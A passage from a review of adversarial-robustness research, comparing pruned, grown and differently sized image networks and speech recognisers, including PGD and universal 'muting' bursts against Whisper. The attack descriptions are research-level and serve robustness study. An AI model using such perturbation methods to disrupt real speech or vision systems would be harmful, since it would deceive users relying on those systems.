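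Lower capacity is also a doubtful explanation for the gains. Jordao and Pedrini deleted single filters from ResNet56 without fine-tuning. For about 80% of the filters, deleting that filter alone raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Removing one filter barely reduces a network's capacity, so it seems that almost any change can produce small gains under FGSM.

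The gains did not depend on weights inherited from the larger network either. When the researchers trained the pruned ResNet56 architecture from scratch, it gained 3.64 points under the better of two training schedules, almost the same as with fine-tuning.

The pruned network also remained vulnerable to most of the perturbations that fooled the original. FGSM images computed on the original ResNet56 reduced the pruned version's accuracy to 32.7%, while images computed on MobileNetV2 reduced it only to 70.3%.

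### Finding a robust function in a larger network

Ye and colleagues asked whether it is better to train a small network adversarially from scratch or to prune a larger one during adversarial training. Their method keeps a second copy of the weights in which only the permitted number of filters is nonzero. While the network trains on PGD examples, a penalty pulls its weights towards this copy, which is updated as the weights change. Because the method removes whole filters, the pruned network has exactly the same shape as the small one trained from scratch, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

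The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks all started at width 16. The MNIST networks are small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks are residual networks.

| Final width | MNIST, from scratch | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 | 87.79 | 34.40 | 37.99 |
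| 2 | 11.35 | 89.95 | 42.45 | 42.86 |
| 4 | 91.38 | 94.77 | 44.99 | 47.19 |
| 8 | 93.51 | 95.44 | 47.28 | 48.00 |
| 16 | 94.65 | not pruned | 49.31 | not pruned |

The smallest MNIST network has the same design as the one that gave the same answer for every input in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. It did the same here when trained from scratch, but the pruned version reached a robust accuracy of 87.8%, or 92.2% when pruning started from width 8. The smallest network therefore had enough capacity for a robust function, but training from scratch did not produce one.

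Better starting weights rarely solved the problem. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of initialising the smallest MNIST network, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations ever produced a network that didn't give the same answer for every input, and its accuracy was much worse than the pruned network's. They also gave small networks the initial weights of larger ones, following the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large network contains a small one whose starting weights happen to train well. At width 1 this failed every time. The pruned network benefited from the larger network's training rather than from its initial weights.

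On CIFAR-10, the network's final size mattered more than whether it was pruned or trained from scratch. Pruning beat training from scratch at every width, but by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. All the pruned networks started from the same width, yet their robust accuracy fell from 48.0% at width 8 to 38.0% at width 1. Starting with a larger network can help training find a robust function, but much of that robustness may be lost when the network is made very small.

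Adversarial training may also leave fewer weights to prune. In Ye and colleagues' VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, it produced fewer near-zero weights than standard training. In a small MNIST experiment by Balda and colleagues, however, it made the weights closer to sparse by their measure. How easily robust networks can be pruned may therefore depend on the architecture, the dataset or the definition of sparsity.

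### Choosing which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that magnitude pruning deletes the wrong connections because a small weight can still matter for robustness. Their method, HYDRA, gives every connection an importance score, initially proportional to its weight. It then adjusts the scores to minimise the loss on adversarial examples, using only the highest-scoring connections at each step. Once the scores settle, it deletes the lower-scoring connections and fine-tunes the rest with adversarial training.

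The choice of which connections to keep made a large difference when few remained. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG16 had 51.9% robust accuracy before pruning, measured with 50-step PGD. After HYDRA removed 99% of its connections, robust accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 34.1% after magnitude pruning and 24.6% for a compact network trained from scratch. At 90% pruning, the three figures were much closer (49.5%, 47.7% and 45.6%).

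Pruning can even create robustness that the original network lacked. Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG16 that had standard training, 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They used adversarial examples to search for the best half of its connections to keep, and left the remaining weights unchanged. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy.

The search for connections is itself a form of adversarial training, so this result is not clear support for smaller networks. The search used the original network's weights, but it selected a new function from an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Deleting half the connections at random would probably not have the same effect.

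The positions of the remaining connections also store information. If a network keeps 1% of its connections, recording which ones takes about eight bits per surviving weight, as much as an 8-bit weight. Counting only nonzero weights therefore understates the information in a heavily pruned network. Removing whole filters allows far fewer choices of what to keep, and it damaged robustness much more. When HYDRA removed half of VGG16's filters, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0%, well below the accuracy after deleting 99% of individual connections.

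### Retesting pruned networks with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. They retested the available methods under the same conditions, on 168 combinations of method, network, dataset and sparsity. In the CIFAR-10 results they could compare with published PGD figures at similar sparsities, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower under AutoAttack.

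The table shows their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, before pruning and after removing 90%, 95% or 99% of individual weights. ADMM is the method of Ye, Xu and colleagues. HARP learns how much to prune from each layer, and PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
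|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |

In all four cases, the unpruned network was the most robust. HARP lost only about four points after removing 99% of the weights, so a robust function can need far fewer weights than were used to learn it. On SVHN, some pruned networks outperformed their originals. For example, HARP raised ResNet18's robust accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% at 95% pruning. However, Piras and colleagues had trouble fitting several methods to SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

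Robustness depended on how the remaining weights were distributed across layers as well as on their number. When magnitude pruning removed 99% of the weights from every layer, ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 30.0%. LAMP, a rule that needs little computation, varies the share removed from each layer, and it raised robust accuracy to 37.0% with the same total number of weights. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that robustness depends on where a network has its parameters.

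Pruning probably simplifies the decision boundary, but Piras and colleagues consider this a problem because a robust boundary has to bend around the perturbed examples. *Deadwooding* (2022) makes the same argument. *Sparse Flows* (2021) illustrates it with a different kind of model, a neural ODE, trained to separate two half-moons of points in a plane. The boundary stayed safely between the classes with up to 84% of the parameters removed, but at 96% it ran very close to one class. A two-dimensional example proves little about photographs, but larger networks also tolerate moderate pruning better than extreme pruning.

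### What distillation and quantisation preserve

The PwoA results support the concern that distillation can copy labels without copying margins. After PwoA removed 95% of ResNet18's weights, clean accuracy was 82.6%, slightly above the teacher's 81.3%, but robust accuracy had dropped from 49.5% to 41.3%. HARP started from the same robust network and kept robust accuracy at 45.7% at the same sparsity by fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The two methods also differ in how they choose which weights to remove, so distillation may not explain the whole gap. With VGG16, PwoA lost much of its clean accuracy too.

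Modest quantisation did much less damage. Sehwag and colleagues stored the weights of their pruned networks in 8 bits, which cut weight storage by another factor of four. Clean and robust accuracy each fell by less than half a point, even at 99% pruning. This suggests that robustness does not depend on very precise weights, but leaves open what happens with only one or two bits. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a method that combines pruning, quantisation and adversarial training, and warns that compressing a network without considering robustness may make it less robust.

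### Growing a network instead

If a large network is useful mainly for finding a robust function, it may not need to be large from the start. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by growing a ResNet-18 during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each of the network's eight blocks starts with a quarter of its normal internal width. At regular intervals, GRAPE widens one block by about 15%. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so the network's function doesn't change until training adjusts them.

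GRAPE chooses the block that appears to be using its capacity most fully. It estimates how many independent directions each block's outputs occupy on adversarial examples, then divides that number by the block's internal width. It also adds a term to the loss that discourages solutions where small changes in the weights cause large changes in the loss.

The table compares versions that need almost the same computation per prediction. It gives parameters and computation relative to the ordinary ResNet-18, and robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

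| Training | Computation | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74 | 51.70 |
| Guided growth, no stabilising | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82 | 53.28 |
| Fixed size, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71 | 56.05 |
| Fixed-order growth, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51 | 56.52 |
| GRAPE | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43 | 56.94 |

GRAPE had 21% fewer parameters than the ordinary network and was 5.2 points more robust, but the stabilising term alone accounts for 4.4 of those points. Growing the blocks in a fixed order added 0.5 points without changing the final architecture, and choosing which block to grow added another 0.4. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Ye, Zhou and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. Growth without the stabilising term gave a larger gain of 1.6 points, but on the same single dataset.

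At the least, starting small did no visible harm, so a network may not need its full size throughout training to find a robust function. But the final network still had almost four-fifths of the usual parameters, far more than the heavily pruned networks that lost robustness in Ye, Xu and colleagues' work. Size seems to matter for both finding and storing a robust function, though storing one can take far fewer weights than finding it.

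## Audio: sound classifiers and speech recognisers

Most experiments on size and robustness use images. Speech recognisers are a useful second test because some come in families whose members share a design and training data but differ greatly in size. In Whisper, the family that researchers have tested most closely, larger models usually resist attacks better, although none is close to robust. Comparisons between sound classifiers are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the classifiers also differ in many other ways.

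### Waveforms, decibels and word errors

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of air pressure measurements taken at regular intervals. Five seconds of mid-quality audio contains 110,250 of them, according to *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019). Many sound classifiers instead use a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, where brightness shows how strong each frequency is at each moment.

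Researchers can reuse image networks and image attacks on spectrograms. But altering a spectrogram pixel by pixel can produce an image that no real sound would have, so a successful attack of this kind doesn't prove that a playable recording would fool the classifier.

For waveforms, researchers often state the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define it as

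SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

where x is the recording and δ is the perturbation. A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation. At 40 dB, the perturbation's l2 length is a hundredth of the recording's. At 35 dB it is about 1/56, at 10 dB about a third, and at 0 dB the two are equally strong. The budget is relative to the recording, so an attacker may change a loud recording more than a quiet one.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate:

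WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / (words in the correct transcript)

A recogniser that outputs nothing has a WER of 100%. One that turns a five-word sentence into eight wrong words has five substitutions and three insertions, so its WER is 160%.

WER under attack differs from robust accuracy. A recogniser's decision boundaries separate one transcript from another, so an attacker crosses one by changing a single word of the output. WER measures how much damage the attacker can do within the budget, which may involve crossing many boundaries.

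### Support vector machines against deep networks

Esmaeilpour and colleagues compared deep networks with support vector machines (SVMs) on recordings of dog barks, sirens, rain and other everyday sounds. An SVM is an older kind of classifier that separates the training examples of different classes by the widest possible gap. The simplest version has flat boundaries. The researchers also built their own system, which shrinks and smooths the spectrogram, summarises each small patch with 64 numbers, and passes the result to an SVM with curved boundaries.

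The table gives their results in per cent for UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short recordings in ten classes. The last three columns are fooling rates, the share of altered recordings that the classifier got wrong. The evasion attack is designed for SVMs, and the other two are designed for neural networks.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
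| GoogLeNet | 91.1 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 44.0 |
| AlexNet | 90.1 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 41.1 |
| Linear SVM | 72.0 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 95.2 |
| SVM with processed input | 86.2 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 62.3 |

The linear SVM's simple, flat boundary did not protect it. Under the attack designed for it, the SVM did slightly worse than either network did under FGSM. It looks much more robust than the networks under FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, but those are transfer attacks when used on an SVM.

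Esmaeilpour and colleagues rank both SVMs as more robust than the networks, based on six attacks. Four of the six were attacks on neural networks, which favours the SVMs. A fifth, label flipping, corrupts the training labels and not the recordings, so it doesn't test robustness to adversarial perturbations.

Another flaw is that the fooling rate, as defined, includes recordings that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack, which puts the SVMs at a disadvantage. On ESC-50, a set of 2,000 recordings in 50 classes, the linear SVM misclassified 48% of the unaltered recordings. Its fooling rate of 69% under FGSM may therefore be due more to poor accuracy than to the attack.

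The system with processed input was fooled less often, at a rate of 62% under the evasion attack. Some of the difference may be real robustness, but the processing steps between the recording and the SVM can also hinder an attacker without moving the decision boundary further from the data.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that SVMs are harder to fool because they work with short lists of features, which give a perturbation fewer ways to affect the output. Their explanation is based on the number of inputs rather than the number of parameters, and does not appeal to Occam's razor or a smoother boundary. When the researchers removed the processing steps one at a time, they found that compressing and smoothing the spectrogram both helped, probably by blurring the fine detail where adversarial changes lie.

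The comparison between the two deep networks is more relevant to model size, and it shows almost no effect. AlexNet normally has about nine times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, yet the attacks on neural networks fooled both at rates within a few percentage points of each other.

### Sound classifiers after adversarial training

In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) tested three depths of ResNet (18, 34 and 56), along with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of these networks on FGSM examples, using two sound datasets and four kinds of spectrogram. They then ran six attacks, one of them black-box, with an l2 limit of 3 on the perturbation.

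Depth made little difference to how easily the networks were fooled. Averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and spectrogram, the attack success score was 53.4% for ResNet-18, 54.6% for ResNet-34 and 54.2% for ResNet-56. ResNet-18 was the hardest to fool in five combinations, ResNet-56 in two and ResNet-34 in one. By the researchers' count, ResNet-56 has only 14% more parameters than ResNet-34, so this is mostly a test of depth.

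Differences between designs were larger. AlexNet had the lowest score in all eight combinations, averaging 51.2%, and GoogLeNet had the highest average, 56.3%. The two differ in both depth and parameter count, so this result is not evidence for either large or small networks.

A different network did best on a second measure. When Alfonso Sallo and colleagues removed the limit, attacks could succeed more than 90% of the time on every network, but they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before adversarial training. This increase was greatest for ResNet-56 in four of the eight combinations. However, the ratio compares each network with its own earlier version, so a network can score well because it was especially fragile before that training.

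### An attacker with 64 numbers

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues allowed the attacker only to make each frequency band louder or quieter by a fixed factor for the whole recording, much like using the tone controls on a stereo. Both networks they tested, a transformer called PaSST and a convolutional network called CNN14, lost much of their accuracy on all three datasets, even with small changes.

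The experiment cannot show whether model size affects robustness. PaSST and CNN14 have different architectures, and PaSST's spectrograms have 128 bands compared with 64 for CNN14, so the attacker has twice as many numbers to adjust. Dettmer and colleagues also applied adversarial training only to PaSST.

It does show that changing only 64 numbers is enough to fool CNN14 on many recordings, whereas an attacker who can edit the waveform directly has more than 100,000 to work with. The true robustness is probably lower than measured. At the largest budget, the attacker can erase the recording by turning every band down to zero, but the search did not reliably find even that solution.

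### Nine versions of Whisper

Whisper is a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI in five sizes, from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters. The four smaller sizes also come in English-only versions, whose names end in ".en". The multilingual models all share the same design and training data, as do the English-only models, so Whisper is much better suited to comparing sizes than a collection of unrelated classifiers is.

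Olivier and Raj attacked all nine versions with PGD, computing a separate perturbation for each of 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The table gives the WER of the multilingual versions in per cent. The white noise was as strong as the speech (0 dB).

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
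| Tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Base | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

Every increase in size reduced the damage. The English-only versions followed the same pattern: their WER at 40 dB fell from 87.8% for tiny.en to 39.3% for medium.en. The pattern also held for all the models when Olivier and Raj limited the perturbation's l-infinity norm instead. The larger models' better accuracy on unaltered speech explains very little of this, because at 40 dB the attack added 90 percentage points to the tiny model's WER and 33 to the large model's.

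Even the large model is far from robust. An adversarial perturbation with 1% of the recording's l2 norm harmed it slightly more than random noise as strong as the speech. The same was true of the other four sizes, so larger models seem to gain tolerance to both kinds of disturbance at similar rates.

However, two models can be similarly robust to attack but differ in their robustness to noise. Olivier and Raj also tested a SpeechBrain recogniser with 165 million parameters, trained only on LibriSpeech. Under attack at 40 dB, its WER was 63.2%, close to the small Whisper model's 61.5%. Under white noise, its WER was 89.1%, compared with 52.0% for the small Whisper model. Whisper's large, varied training set apparently helped with noise but not with attacks, whereas greater model size helped with both.

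The comparison used the same number of PGD steps for every model, which may have been too few for the larger ones.

Olivier and Raj also tried a harder attack, to make Whisper transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. It succeeded on 82% of recordings for the tiny multilingual model, 53% for small, 65% for medium and 82% for large. They used only 17 recordings, so each one changes the rate by about six points, and these figures show no reliable trend.

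The size of the perturbations is more informative. Their average SNR fell steadily from 36.6 dB for the tiny multilingual model to 26.6 dB for the large one. Relative to the recording, the perturbations were therefore about three times as large for the large model, which has 40 times as many parameters. The English-only versions showed no such trend, and their averages ranged from 38.7 to 41.3 dB. The averages are also hard to interpret, because Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, but the averages for the medium and large models are below that.

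### One sound that silences a model

Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special marker for the end of the text. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a 0.64-second burst of sound that would make the model output this marker immediately when played before any speech. They computed a separate burst for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on 2,939 recordings not used to create it.

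The table shows the percentage of recordings for which the model transcribed nothing. The last four columns show results for the multilingual models when translating speech into English. For these, the researchers reused the bursts they had computed for transcription.

| Size | English-only | Multilingual | From French | From German | From Russian | From Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
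| Base | 99.0 | 99.5 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 98.6 | 98.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 99.5 | 97.8 | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

Model size hardly mattered for transcription. The attack failed about five times as often on the medium multilingual model as on the tiny one, but it still succeeded almost every time, and medium.en was no harder to silence than the smaller models. Success rates this close to 100% could hide a real difference, because if the attack budget is large enough to defeat every model easily, the success rate can't show which has the larger margins.

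Larger models seem to do better in the translation results, at least for French and German, but these results measure how well an attack carries over from one task to another. An attacker targeting translation would compute the burst for that task, and might then do just as well on the medium model. The Korean figures also vary too much for size alone to explain them.

Finding a burst took more work on larger models. Raina and colleagues went through their training recordings 40 times for the tiny and base models, 120 times for small and 160 times for medium. Total computing time on one processor rose from about half an hour to more than eight hours. Part of that increase comes from running a bigger network, but the extra passes suggest that the search itself was harder.

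With four times as many passes, the medium models were nearly as easy to silence as the tiny ones. In their PGD experiments on Whisper, Olivier and Raj gave every model size the same number of steps, so some of the advantage they measured for larger models could come from stopping the attack too early, but the two attacks are too different to tell how much.

### Tighter limits

Raina and colleagues made the burst shorter or quieter so that the success rate would no longer be close to its maximum. The success rate then fell faster on larger models, and faster on multilingual models than on English-only ones. For very short bursts, it dropped to nearly zero on every multilingual model.

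One proposed explanation for why larger and multilingual models are harder to attack is that they had more training data. This could explain the difference between the multilingual and English-only versions, since the multilingual ones had about 240,000 extra hours of speech. It can't explain the effect of size, because all the multilingual models were trained on the same recordings.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, measured the effect of volume more finely on two English-only models, one six times the size of the other. The limit in the table is the largest value the burst may reach, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sound.

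| Amplitude limit | Tiny.en silenced (%) | Small.en silenced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 74.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 97.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 94.2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 95.4 |

The smaller model looks eight times as vulnerable as the larger one at an amplitude limit of 0.0025, but the two are almost the same at 0.005. An experimenter who tested only one limit could therefore conclude that size matters enormously or hardly at all. Judging by where each model passes 50%, the attacker needs roughly twice the amplitude for the larger model.

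Results were less consistent with shorter bursts. With the amplitude limit at 0.005, a 0.2-second burst silenced tiny.en more often than small.en (21.6% against 4.0%). A 0.3-second burst silenced small.en more often (69.1% against 37.6%), as did a 0.4-second burst. At 0.5 seconds, tiny.en was again silenced more often (100% against 73.7%).

These reversals probably come more from the search than from the models. A longer burst should never be less effective than a shorter one, because the attacker could leave the extra time silent. Yet the success rate on small.en fell from 94.8% at 0.4 seconds to 73.7% at 0.5. Wong and Shen ran most settings only once, with 250 test recordings, and stopped every search after at most 45 minutes or 30 passes. Raina and colleagues used more passes for every model, and four times as many for small.en. The 9.4% at the quieter setting may therefore understate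 how vulnerable small.en is.

Wong and Shen also tried an easier goal, in which the model may output a few words before it stops. At an amplitude limit of 0.005, the attack raised the WER to 99.9% on tiny.en but only 53.1% on small.en. They warn that the search on small.en had not finished, so the gap is not good evidence that small.en is more robust.

### Attacks that don't transfer between sizes

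Bursts computed for one Whisper model failed on the others. Raina and colleagues tested the burst for the multilingual tiny model on base, small and medium, and the burst for medium on the three smaller models. The success rate was 0% in every case. Wong and Shen found the same in both directions between tiny.en and small.en. Measuring robustness only with bursts computed for another model would therefore have made every size look perfectly secure.

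Some bursts work on several models. Raina and colleagues computed one burst on all four English-only models together, and it silenced tiny.en on 95.1% of recordings and medium.en on 98.3%, but had no effect on base.en or small.en. Another, computed on three models, worked on tiny.en and base.en but not small.en. Closeness in size did not predict which models would share a weakness.

Raina and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the end-of-text marker having no natural sound. All the models have to respond to the spoken word "zoo" in a similar way, but different models can link the marker to different noises. To test this, they measured how each model's internal representation of the marker relates to those of ordinary words, and how much that relationship changes between models. Between tiny.en and base.en it changed by 12.1, compared with an average of 3.5 for ordinary words.

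The explanation is plausible, but this measure predicts poorly which models can share a burst. By the researchers' own threshold, tiny.en should not share a burst with base.en or medium.en, but their experiments found a shared burst for each pair.

### Tailored and universal perturbations

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper with several other families of speech recognisers. It used two kinds of attack, at strengths from 40 dB to 10 dB. One computes a new perturbation for each recording, while the other computes a single universal perturbation from practice recordings and adds it to every test recording. The last two columns of the table give the rise in WER, in percentage points, for English speech.

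| Model | Parameters (millions) | WER on clean speech (%) | Rise, universal | Rise, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 74 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Wav2Vec large | 317 | 9.7 | 16.6 | 31.1 |
| Wav2Vec large, self-trained | 317 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Canary | 1,000 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
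| Parakeet CTC | 1,100 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 71.2 |

Within the Whisper family, tailored perturbations did much less damage to the larger models, as in Olivier and Raj's experiment, but universal perturbations did slightly more damage to them. Shah and colleagues comment that universal perturbations generalise less well from one recording to another on the smaller models.

This is a minor point in favour of smaller models. Whisper base did 3.5 points better than Whisper large under the universal attack, but 35 points worse under the tailored one. In Spanish, even the universal attack raised the WER more for the smaller model, by 19.5 points for base against 13.7 for large. If a universal perturbation fails, that also shows only that no single sound works on most recordings, and a different sound may still work on each.

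Wav2Vec large resisted tailored attacks best, although it has about a fifth as many parameters as Whisper large. Its size is unlikely to be the reason, because the self-trained version has the same number of parameters and the same attack raised its WER by ten points more. The self-trained version resisted the universal attack better, however. The two versions differ mainly in training, which used 960 hours of speech for the original and 60,000 for the self-trained version.

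Shah and colleagues point to architecture instead. Wav2Vec and HuBERT use a method called CTC, which predicts letters for each short slice of sound. Whisper and Canary generate the transcript one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. CTC models did best against adversarial attacks overall, but Parakeet CTC did worse than every other model in the table except Whisper base.

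The attack may also be stronger against some designs than others, because it is designed to increase the model's training loss, and some losses may cause more gradient masking than others. Comparisons within a model family mostly avoid this problem.

Shah and colleagues fitted a line to the rise in WER across all the models and found that larger models tended to be more robust. The amount of training data had only a minor influence. Larger models were also more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and Wav2Vec families, but not within HuBERT.

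The Spanish versions of Wav2Vec are the clearest exception. Tailored attacks raised the WER by 33.8 points for the base model and 71.0 for the large one, and universal attacks raised it by 10.0 and 33.9. The base model was much less accurate on clean speech, with a WER of 25.7% compared with 6.8%, but after adding the rise from tailored attacks, its WER is still lower (59.5% against 77.8%). The two models come from different projects, so differences in training may explain the gap.

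### Limiting the signal instead of the network

Removing information from a recording before it reaches the network can block an attack. This is different from making the network smaller, though the two are easy to confuse because both are forms of simplification. A filter that cuts out high frequencies, for example, removes the high-frequency part of a perturbation whether the network has 39 million parameters or 1,550 million.

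Wong and Shen tried such a filter on tiny.en, which their burst of sound could silence on every recording without the filter. Removing frequencies above about 7 kHz cut the success rate to 35% and hardly changed the number of errors on unaltered speech. But the effect was erratic. The burst still worked 99.5% of the time with a cut-off of 7.5 kHz, and 55% of the time with a stricter cut-off of 5 kHz. Compressing the signal as telephone networks do had no effect.

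The burst in these tests was designed without accounting for the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could compute a new burst using only the frequencies it lets through, and the protection might no longer work.

Adding noise that destroys information can help a small model even more. Olivier and Raj tested the base version of Whisper with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every recording before the model transcribes it. The table compares the smoothed model's WER, in per cent, with that of two unprotected models.

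| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74 | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Base with smoothing | 74 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| Large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

With smoothing, the base model made fewer errors under attack than a model 21 times its size. Smoothing also almost tripled its errors on unaltered speech, and stronger noise raised the WER on that speech to 18.9%. Random noise can cause gradient masking, so a stronger attack could do more damage than PGD did here. Olivier and Raj did not try smoothing on the larger models, which tolerate noise better and might have gained robustness with less loss of accuracy.
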